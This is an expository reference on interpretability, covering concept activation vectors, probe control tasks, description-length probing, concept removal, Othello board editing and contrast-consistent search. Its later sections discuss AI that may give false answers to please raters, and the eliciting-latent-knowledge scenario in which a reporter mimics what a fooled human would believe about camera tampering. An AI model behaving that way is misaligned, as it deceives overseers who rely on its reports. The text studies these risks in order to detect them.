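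Fifty people also used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the output, to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar write in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) that people were almost always right when they saw TCAV scores instead, but the 2017 paper describes only the trial with saliency maps. The experiment also used just two concepts, which are easy to tell apart.

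In a medical test, the researchers applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. This was consistent with the network's known tendency to grade mild cases too high. The doctor the researchers consulted wanted the network to give this sign less weight.

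### What a derivative adds to probe accuracy

A probe's accuracy depends only on the layers up to the one it reads, but the derivative of the output along a concept's direction also depends on the layers after it. If those later layers don't use the direction, the derivative is zero, even when a probe can accurately read the concept from it.

A nonzero derivative is harder to interpret, because a CAV is a direction for detecting a concept, but TCAV uses it as a direction for changing the concept. In the previous section's second example, stripes shifted the activation by (1, 0), but the direction that separated zebras from horses was (1, −1). Suppose the score for a class "sunny scene" equals the second coordinate, so its gradient is (0, 1). Stripes have no effect on this score, yet its derivative along (1, −1) is negative, which would wrongly suggest that stripes lower it. The difference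 of means, (1, 0), gives the correct derivative of zero, provided that the same proportion of zebras and horses stand in the sun.

The derivative is also local, because it describes an arbitrarily small step from one activation. Suppose that moving a distance *t* along the CAV changes the class score by ReLU(*t* − 1). The derivative at the start is zero, but a step of 3 raises the score by 2. RCAV therefore takes a step of fixed length α and measures

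*s* = *p*(*a* + α*v*) − *p*(*a*),

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the class. Pfau and colleagues used α = 10.

They checked both methods on images of lymph-node tissue. They trained a network on images in which cancerous tissue had higher contrast, then changed the contrast of each test image by 3 per cent and measured how much the prediction changed. At the layer where TCAV did worst, RCAV identified the more contrast-sensitive image in a pair 92 per cent of the time and TCAV 45 per cent, slightly below chance. At three other layers, RCAV was right for 83 to 91 per cent of pairs and TCAV for 68 to 70 per cent.

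On pictures of clothing with different textures, the figures were 64 per cent for RCAV and 53 per cent for TCAV. Changing the texture moved the activation in different directions for different pictures, so no single vector could represent the change well. A longer step can also produce activations that no real image would cause, which is a problem for all interventions on activations.

Yeh and colleagues describe a *completeness score* to test whether the chosen concepts explain the whole prediction, which even a correct TCAV score cannot show. It divides the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores alone by the network's accuracy, after subtracting chance from both. If the two accuracies are 70 and 90 per cent and chance is 50 per cent, the completeness is 20/40, or 0.5.

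### Layers, related concepts and position

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) used Elements, a set of synthetic images that each contain four coloured and textured shapes, to study three further weaknesses. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", so the researchers knew which concepts mattered.

CAVs for the same concept at two different layers generally have different effects. Two such vectors can provably have the same effect on every input only if the function between the layers is linear, or linear plus a function that repeats exactly along the CAV. A ReLU does not meet this condition, because it passes on changes to positive coordinates but not to negative ones.

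In one network, "cross" had a positive effect on a class at one layer and a negative effect at the next, although the CAVs at both layers were more than 93 per cent accurate. Layers were split evenly between positive and negative effects in only 5.5 per cent of cases on Elements and 2.1 per cent on ImageNet. But in 23 per cent of cases on Elements and 14 per cent on ImageNet, at least a quarter of the layers showed the opposite effect from the majority. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. They leave out any layer followed only by linear operations, because the gradient there is the same for every image and each CAV's score must be 0 or 1.

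Related concepts can produce misleading scores even within one layer. When all colours and shapes were equally common in training, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high for striped triangles at several layers. In a second version of the data, triangles were the only red shapes, and "red" scored high too. Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on red. The CAV for "red" pointed partly towards "triangle". According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), probes share this problem. Computing the cosine between the CAVs of related concepts is the recommended check, and it can reveal the overlap but not remove it.

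A CAV may represent a concept at only one position in the image. Many image networks keep activations on a grid, so one can check for this by calculating the length of the part of the CAV that belongs to each cell. When the concept images showed stripes only on one side, the CAV had almost no weight on the other side. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left scored high, while those for stripes on the right often had no significant effect. To address this, one can map these lengths and, where position should not matter, flip the concept images at random.

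### The choice of negative examples

Nicolson and colleagues also trained a network to recognize melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested it for 12 concepts that dermatologists use. With random skin images as negative examples, the CAVs were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent. But the most similar CAVs were then often those for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, probably because they had the same negative examples.

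The researchers concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores looked convincing. Many were consistent across layers, and irregular structures raised the score for melanoma, as a doctor would expect.

The significance test cannot detect a bad choice of negative images, because every new batch comes from the same pool. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that different collections of example images led to very different explanations. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) used an adversarial attack to show how strongly a CAV can depend on the negatives. As one remedy, Kim and colleagues used *relative CAVs* in many of their experiments. A relative CAV for stripes, for example, separates striped images from dotted and meshed ones instead of random ones. This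 makes the comparison explicit, but it cannot show whether texture matters at all, only which of these textures matters most.

*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reduces the variation between CAVs from different random batches. It subtracts the mean activation of all the images from the mean of the concept images, which gives the same direction as the difference of class means. This was on average 46 times faster than training a linear classifier, and about as accurate. For ResNet-50, CAVs from different random batches had an average cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.40 for the classifier, whose training was also partly random. The speed makes it practical to test many layers, as Nicolson and colleagues advise. But a stable CAV can still point in the wrong direction, and Schmalwasser and colleagues left related concepts and disagreement between layers to future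 work.

### Classifiers trained on a known concept

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested whether TCAV could identify the skin feature that a classifier had been trained to detect. They trained 16 classifiers, each for one of four features, on pairs of images that differed in that feature but were closely matched on six others. TCAV passed if it ranked the right feature first, with a significant score, in at least six of eight settings. It passed for 11 of the 16 classifiers. When the researchers retrained a classifier with a different random seed, TCAV's concept rankings for the two versions had an average correlation of only 0.32.

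The researchers compared TCAV with a method that changes the image instead of the activation. They used a generative model to produce versions of a skin image with more or less of a feature, and measured how the classifier's output changed. This method identified the right feature for all 16 classifiers, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.88 after retraining. However, the generator often altered several features at once. The labels for the 16 classifiers also came from the same neural network that had labelled the generator's training images, so the classifiers and the generator could share that network's mistakes. When the researchers used labels from a second network, the image method again passed for three features, but the fourth had too few matched pairs to test.

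## Testing what a probe's accuracy proves

Suppose a linear probe uses a network's activations to label the words of new sentences as nouns, verbs and so on, and gets 97 per cent of them right. This proves that a classifier can decode the part of speech from the activations. It doesn't prove that the network has made the part of speech easy to decode, because the probe may have learned most of the task during its own training, or the part of speech may have been just as easy to decode from the network's input. It also doesn't prove that the network uses the part of speech to produce its output.

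A probe's accuracy on held-out examples supports only the claim that the concept can be decoded from the network's activations. To find out whether the network made decoding easier, researchers compare that accuracy with the accuracy of probes trained on random labels and of probes on untrained networks. To find out whether the network uses the concept, they have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

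### Control tasks and selectivity

Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that can recognize a word from its activation can therefore memorize a tag for it and ignore the rest of the sentence. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how well probes can memorize tags by using a *control task*, which gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed, randomly chosen tag. If "dog" gets the adverb tag, it counts as an adverb in every sentence. Because the tags follow no rule, the probe has to memorize them word by word. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

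The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. There were 45 tags and about 40,000 training sentences.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden neurons beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by more than 20 on the random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. This probe also tended to tag singular names ending in *s*, such as "Dataproducts", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe itself created a distinction by combining separate signs of plurals and of names. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching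 off neurons during training, did not make the multilayer probes more selective on this task.

Selectivity results were less clear on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer was right 92.3 per cent of the time, against 89.0 per cent for the nearest equivalent of a linear probe. But the hidden-layer probe scored 93.0 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity was negative. The extra 3.3 points could come from information encoded non-linearly in ELMo or from the probe's capacity.

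Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes for part of speech scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 per cent on its second, and 96.3 per cent on an untrained layer that received ELMo's word vectors. The second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained one, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there must rely less on memorized words for its accuracy.

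A control task tests only for the shortcut its designers had in mind. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

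Critics dispute what the original control task measures. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the task's ideal solution is a lookup table, so choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing probes that memorize badly. They see no reason to penalize memorization, because it is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets the labels by prompting the language model itself. The method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which made it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations contain no information about random tags, since each tag depends on the word's identity, which activations do contain.

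### Untrained networks and description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needed a thousand examples and the other a million. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) includes this effort in the measurement by counting the bits a sender would need to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the activations.

If both sides have a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p*, the sender needs −log₂ *p* bits for that label. This is close to zero when the probe is confident and right. At first, however, the receiver has no trained probe. In the *online code*, the sender transmits a first block of labels without one. Both sides then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. With *K* possible labels and blocks that end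 at examples *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*_S, the total is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ *p*ᵢ(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ examples, and *j* runs over the next block.

Suppose, for example, there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and both sides train probes after 100 and 500 of them. The first 100 labels take one bit each. If the probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 after those 100 examples, each later label takes 0.152 bits, for a total of 100 + 900 × 0.152 ≈ 237 bits. If the probe can only guess until it has seen 500 examples, the total is 100 + 400 + 500 × 0.152 = 576 bits. The final probes are equally accurate, but the labels were easier to learn in the first case.

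Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's two tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. On ELMo's word vectors, which lie below its first layer, the probe predicted random tags more accurately (96.3 per cent) than real ones (93.7 per cent), but the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. On the first layer, the description lengths were 515 and 96 kilobits. They also tried ten probe designs on the word vectors. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter description length for the real ones.

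A second version, the *variational code*, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes unnecessary neurons during training. On ELMo's first layer, it reduced the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 neurons for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random tags.

The researchers also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the word vectors. On a larger set of part-of-speech labels, probes on the first layer were 97.8 per cent accurate for the trained network and 95.7 per cent for the copy. The online code took 192 kilobits for the trained network, 294 for the copy and 462 for the word vectors alone. The random layer therefore achieved about 60 per cent of the trained layer's saving over the word vectors, presumably because it mixes neighbouring words into each activation. As with Alain and Bengio's digit network, the input alone would have been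 too weak a baseline.

The two codes usually agreed, but they differed on the second layer in the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. There, the variational code was slightly shorter for the untrained copy, while the online code was shorter for the trained network.

### Can activations contain more information than the input?

Pimentel and colleagues object to the idea of measuring how much a network "encodes" about a label. The natural measure, they argue, is mutual information,

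*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*).

Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label *T*, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who has seen the activations *R*. A theorem known as the data-processing inequality states that no function of an input can contain more information about a label than the input itself:

*I*(*T*; *f*(*S*)) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*).

Pimentel and colleagues also assume that the language model BERT never gives exactly the same activation to two different words in context. An observer with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence from the activations, so the activations would contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. We would know this before training a probe. The same holds for an untrained network that gives different sentences different activations.

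The argument also reverses the usual advice to prefer simple probes. An imperfect probe leaves more uncertainty than an ideal observer would, so the mutual information estimated from its loss is too low on average. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate, even if that probe is large. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and activations that encode it.

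However, neither a probe nor the next layer of the network is an ideal observer. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but most people can read only the original. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network may make information easier to extract, but urge researchers to define "easier" more precisely. A simple probe's success suggests that later parts of the network could use the information too.

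Their own experiments show the difference between how much information activations contain and how easily a probe can extract it. In 11 languages, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations contain everything that the word alone reveals about its part of speech. Yet the estimate of this information was higher for BERT than for fastText in only five languages, and in Turkish it was lower by 4.2 per cent of the total uncertainty about part of speech. With limited training data, the probes failed to extract information that BERT's activations must have contained.

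Ease of extraction can be defined using description length. Compared with a code that ignores the activations, a code that uses them to encode the labels saves, on average, no more bits than the mutual information between activations and labels. It saves fewer when the probe is complicated or slow to learn. Lee and colleagues describe another proposal, to interpret accuracy together with the probe's complexity. Under both proposals, ease of extraction depends on the type of probe as well as the activations.

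### Removing a concept

To test whether a network uses a concept, one can remove it from the activations and run the remaining layers. If *v* is the concept direction, scaled to length 1, then

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *v*)*v*

removes the component of the activation *x* along *v*. A probe that reads *v* now gives every input the same score, but the concept may still be readable along other directions. In the earlier example where sunlight affected both coordinates, removing (1, −1), the direction that separates zebras from horses, still lets a new linear probe classify three of the four photographs correctly. *Refit the Probe* (2026) has the subtitle "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

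*Iterative nullspace projection* deals with this by repeating the removal. It trains a linear classifier with a weight matrix *W* and replaces each activation by

*x*′ = (*I* − *W*ᵀ(*WW*ᵀ)⁻¹*W*)*x*,

assuming that the rows of *W* are linearly independent. This removes every direction that the classifier reads. It then trains a new classifier on the result, and stops when a classifier can do hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

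In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this method on BERT's final activations, then measured how well BERT's last step could still predict each word. The input included the word to be predicted, so accuracy was about 94 per cent before they removed any directions. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Concept | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
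|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, which is evidence that BERT uses it. Removing information about where phrases end did no damage, although a probe could detect it well above chance. Across all six concepts, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only about 0.09. Six concepts are too few to show that the two are unrelated, and the number of directions removed also varied widely. But the phrase-end result is enough to show that a probe can detect a concept the model doesn't use.

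The result applies to one layer and one kind of input. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, so that BERT had to infer it from the context, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while random removal lowered it only to 57.3. The effect of removing part-of-speech information also varied between kinds of word. Accuracy fell from 82 to 17 per cent for masked determiners, such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 for nouns. In one sentence, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and" after part-of-speech information was removed.

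### Adding or replacing a concept

Instead of removing a component, one can set it to a chosen value *c*, or shift it by a chosen amount α:

*x*′ = *x* + (*c* − *x* · *v*)*v* or *x*′ = *x* + α*v*.

Removal is the special case where *c* = 0, but 0 is not always a neutral value. In the table at the start of this reference, the second coordinate was 3 for zebras and 1 for horses. Setting it to 0 would make every animal look less striped than a horse, while setting it to the average, 2, would favour neither horses nor zebras.

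Removing a component of a network's representation can show that the output depends on a concept. Adding or replacing a component allows a more specific test, because researchers can predict what the output should become if the concept changes. Board games suit this test well because their rules determine exactly which moves are legal on an altered board.

### Editing the board in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal play to predict legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, such as "C4", without the rules or the board. Its top prediction was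 illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Another version, trained after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02 per cent, which rules out simple memorization.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20.4 per cent on the trained network and 26.7 per cent on an untrained copy. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7 per cent on the trained network, but only to 25.4 per cent on the copy. These probes evidently could not work out the board themselves, so training must have made it much easier to decode. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

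*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) introduced the relabelling described earlier. Replacing "black" and "white" with "mine" for the discs of the player to move and "yours" for the opponent's made linear probes almost perfectly accurate.

The labels mattered so much because a disc's colour is the product of two variables. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *b* be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Then *mb* is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Even if *m* and *b* each have their own direction, reading their product is the same-sign problem from the earlier section, which a probe with a hidden layer can solve but a linear probe can't. The network didn't need to compute the product, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both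 players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

Both teams went on to edit the board. Li and colleagues chose a square and used their non-linear probe to find the change in the activation *x* that would make the probe report a new board *B*′. They repeated the step

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*,

where *L* is the probe's loss and α the step size. Nanda and colleagues simply added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on that square, with a suitable multiplier.

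To score an edit, the researchers counted the *N* legal moves on the altered board and took the network's *N* most probable moves. Each illegal move on this list counted as one error, and so did each legal move missing from it. The table gives the average number of errors over 1,000 positions.

| Edit | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, board reachable in legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
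| Li and colleagues, unreachable board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, disc changes owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.02 |

One wrong move produces two errors, so an average of 0.10 errors means about one wrong move in every 20 positions. The result for unreachable boards is especially convincing because no training game could have contained them, so the network must have computed the legal moves from the edited activations.

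The network's representation of the board does not fully explain how it finds legal moves, however. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. The network may have a simpler method for these positions, when few squares remain empty. But editing the board representation late in the game still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network continued to use it.

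In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello. They recovered the board layout without labels and with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

### How interventions can mislead

An edit that pushes an activation outside its normal range may change the output because the network is malfunctioning, whatever concept the edit targeted. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of dimensions at random. Removing grammatical relations required deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random deletion did nearly as much damage. When the word was masked, accuracy was 4.67 per cent after either deletion, so that test gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. The Othello edits are less open to this objection,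 because a malfunctioning network would be unlikely to produce the right moves for the edited board.

Removal can also delete other concepts that correlate with the target. In the example with zebras and sunlight, a second round of projection would remove the only direction left, and with it both sunlight and stripes. Elazar and colleagues tested for such losses by giving BERT's last step the correct label for the removed concept and retraining that step. Accuracy recovered fully for broad part of speech, to 97.3 per cent, but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, where the projection had evidently removed other useful information. Even full recovery doesn't prove that only the target was removed, because the label may allow the retrained step to compensate for other losses.

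A network may also use a concept even when an intervention has little effect. Nullspace projection removes only what a linear classifier can read, and later layers may recover the concept from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words unmasked, probe accuracy on later layers fell by only about 6 to 13 points. In the Othello network, both teams had to edit several layers. Li and colleagues found that the layer after an edit could change a disc back to its original colour, apparently because it still had access to unedited activations.

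Even a successful intervention may not show that the network uses everything the probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and by importance to the model, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Removing features that the probe shared with the model reversed up to 27 per cent of the outputs while the text remained coherent. Removing equally many features that mattered only to the probe reversed 6 per cent, and removing random sets reversed 1 per cent. Removing the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's own score, so a change in that score does not establish that the model's output has changed.

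## Contrast-consistent search for truth without labels

Almost every probe described so far learned from labelled examples. But people cannot label a statement as true or false when nobody knows the answer, and if they judge wrongly, a probe trained on their labels learns to reproduce the mistake. A language model's written answers can be wrong for similar reasons. Burns, Ye and colleagues (*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, 2022) point out that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may give false answers that the raters cannot check.

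In either case, the model may still represent the correct answer internally, as *latent knowledge*. Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) to look for such knowledge. CCS trains a truth probe using the logical rule that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the correct answer to the same question, rather than using labels or the model's own answers.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

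A year earlier, the Alignment Research Center had published a report on a closely related problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. A neural network, the predictor, receives camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the plan whose predicted footage looks best to people. However, some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looks normal. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such facts.

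An obvious approach is to train a second network, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's activations. People would train it on simple cases in which they are sure what happened, but at least two different reporters would answer those cases correctly. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage.

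| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera | No | Yes |

The training cases resemble the first two rows, where the answers agree. The reporters differ only in the last row, which people cannot label reliably. If people also mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it copies their mistakes.

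Better labels help only up to a point. If a person secretly tampers with the camera and then labels the footage, the labels will be correct even where other people would be fooled, so a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would lose accuracy. But a reporter that checked for every trick a human operator might think of would fit all the labels and still miss tampering that exploits physics unknown to people.

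Christiano and colleagues also considered ways to favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the labels. One is to penalize complexity, because the human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But for a large enough predictor, the dictionary could be more complex than the model of human reasoning. Another is to penalize answers that are inconsistent across different inputs, but a bad reporter might learn to make its answers look consistent. The researchers rejected a strategy as soon as they could describe one possible case in which it would fail, so their counterexamples do not show that these strategies would fail in practice.

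Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the most probable answer given the system's beliefs. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. The theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method does not favor any particular system among those that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one, because both earn the same reward on every training case.

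The theorem applies to feedback that depends only on a system's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that also examine the network's activations, such as CCS.

### Contrast pairs and separate centering

CCS starts with a set of yes-or-no questions. For each question, the user writes a *contrast pair* of texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Any two opposite answers will do, so a pair for a film review might end in "positive" and "negative". The user runs both texts through the language model and records an activation for each, usually at the last token.

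The two activations in a pair differ for two main reasons. The texts end in different words, and one text is true while the other is false. Only the second difference matters here, but the first may be much larger. Suppose that the first coordinate of an imaginary layer depends on the final word and the second on whether the text is true:

| Question | Answer in the text | True? | Activation | After separate centering |
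|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? | No | No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | Yes | No | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | Yes | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

A probe that reads the first coordinate would rate every "Yes" text as true and every "No" text as false. Its ratings would be consistent, but it would answer "yes" to every question. Subtracting the mean of all four activations would not help, because that mean is (0, 0).

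Burns and colleagues therefore center the two groups separately. If μ⁺ is the mean of the "Yes" activations and μ⁻ the mean of the "No" activations, the centered activations are

*x̃*⁺ = *x*⁺ − μ⁺ and *x̃*⁻ = *x*⁻ − μ⁻.

In the example, μ⁺ is (5, 0) and μ⁻ is (−5, 0). Subtracting them sets the first coordinate to zero in every row, leaving only the difference between true and false. The researchers also rescaled the activations but found this less important.

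### The probe and its two losses

The probe has the same form as logistic regression. It applies the sigmoid function to *w* · *x̃* + *b*, which gives a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the text is true. Let *p*⁺ be the result for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ the result for the "No" text. Since there are no labels, training cannot compare these numbers with the right answers. It minimizes the average of two other quantities over all pairs:

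*L* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ { [*p*ᵢ⁺ − (1 − *p*ᵢ⁻)]² + min(*p*ᵢ⁺, *p*ᵢ⁻)² }.

The first term, the *consistency loss*, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term, the *confidence loss*, is zero when at least one probability is zero.

After training, the probe has two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes", namely *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. They need not be exactly equal, so CCS averages them:

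*p*(yes) = ½ [*p*⁺ + (1 − *p*⁻)].

If the average is above 0.5, the answer is "yes". The table gives the losses and the averaged answer for five possible pairs of probabilities.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | *p*(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
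| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows why the consistency loss is not enough by itself. A probe with *w* = 0 and *b* = 0 ignores the activations and gives 0.5 for every text, yet its consistency loss is zero. The confidence loss penalizes this probe, but by itself it would allow the third row, in which the probe rates every text as false. Only a probe that rates one text in each pair as true and the other as false can bring the total loss close to zero.

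With *w* = (0, 10) and *b* = 0, the probe maps the centered activations in the earlier example to probabilities above 0.9999 for the true texts and below 0.0001 for the false ones, so the total loss is almost zero. Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times from random starting weights and kept the version with the lowest loss, which also required no labels.

### Which end means "true"

The direction *w* = (0, −10) would have produced the same loss while rating every true text as false and every false text as true. In general, if a probe's two probabilities always add up to 1, reversing the signs of *w* and *b* swaps them. A pair of (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.1, 0.9), and both have a loss of 0.01. CCS therefore divides the questions into two groups but does not determine which group has the answer "yes".

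Burns and colleagues tried both possibilities on each test set and reported the higher accuracy. The reported figures therefore depend on the test labels for this one choice, although training used no labels. Taking the higher accuracy also raises the chance level slightly. With 400 test questions, random guessing would score about 52 per cent on average instead of 50.

The paper sketches a way to tell which end of the probe means "true" without using labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" at opposite ends. If it has separated true from false, exactly one of these statements is true. The combined statement "Cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" must then be false, so the probe puts it at the false end. Joining the statements with "or" instead gives a true statement, which identifies the true end. This works only if the model can also evaluate combined statements,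 and Burns and colleagues describe it as possible in principle.

### The experiments of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets. GPT-J predicts the next token, while RoBERTa and DeBERTa learned to fill in missing words. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The datasets covered sentiment, news topics, common sense, story endings, questions about a passage and whether one text implies another. The researchers drew 1,000 examples from nine of the datasets and 500 from the tenth, with equal numbers of each answer. They used about nine differently worded prompts per dataset, and they trained the probes on 60 per cent of the examples and tested them on the rest.

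The researchers compared CCS with *zero-shot* answers, which come from asking the model directly and comparing the probabilities it gives to the two possible answers. Some models favour one answer whatever the question, so a calibrated version moves the threshold until each answer comes up half the time. This raised accuracy by about 5 points. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are not designed to answer questions this way, so they were first trained to judge whether one text implies another. A logistic regression trained with labels on the same activations served as an upper limit for CCS.

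The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over datasets and prompts. The two clustering methods, explained below, also use no labels.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Clustering by principal component | Clustering by two-peak search | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 61.9 | 78.1 |
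| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 67.4 | 84.6 |
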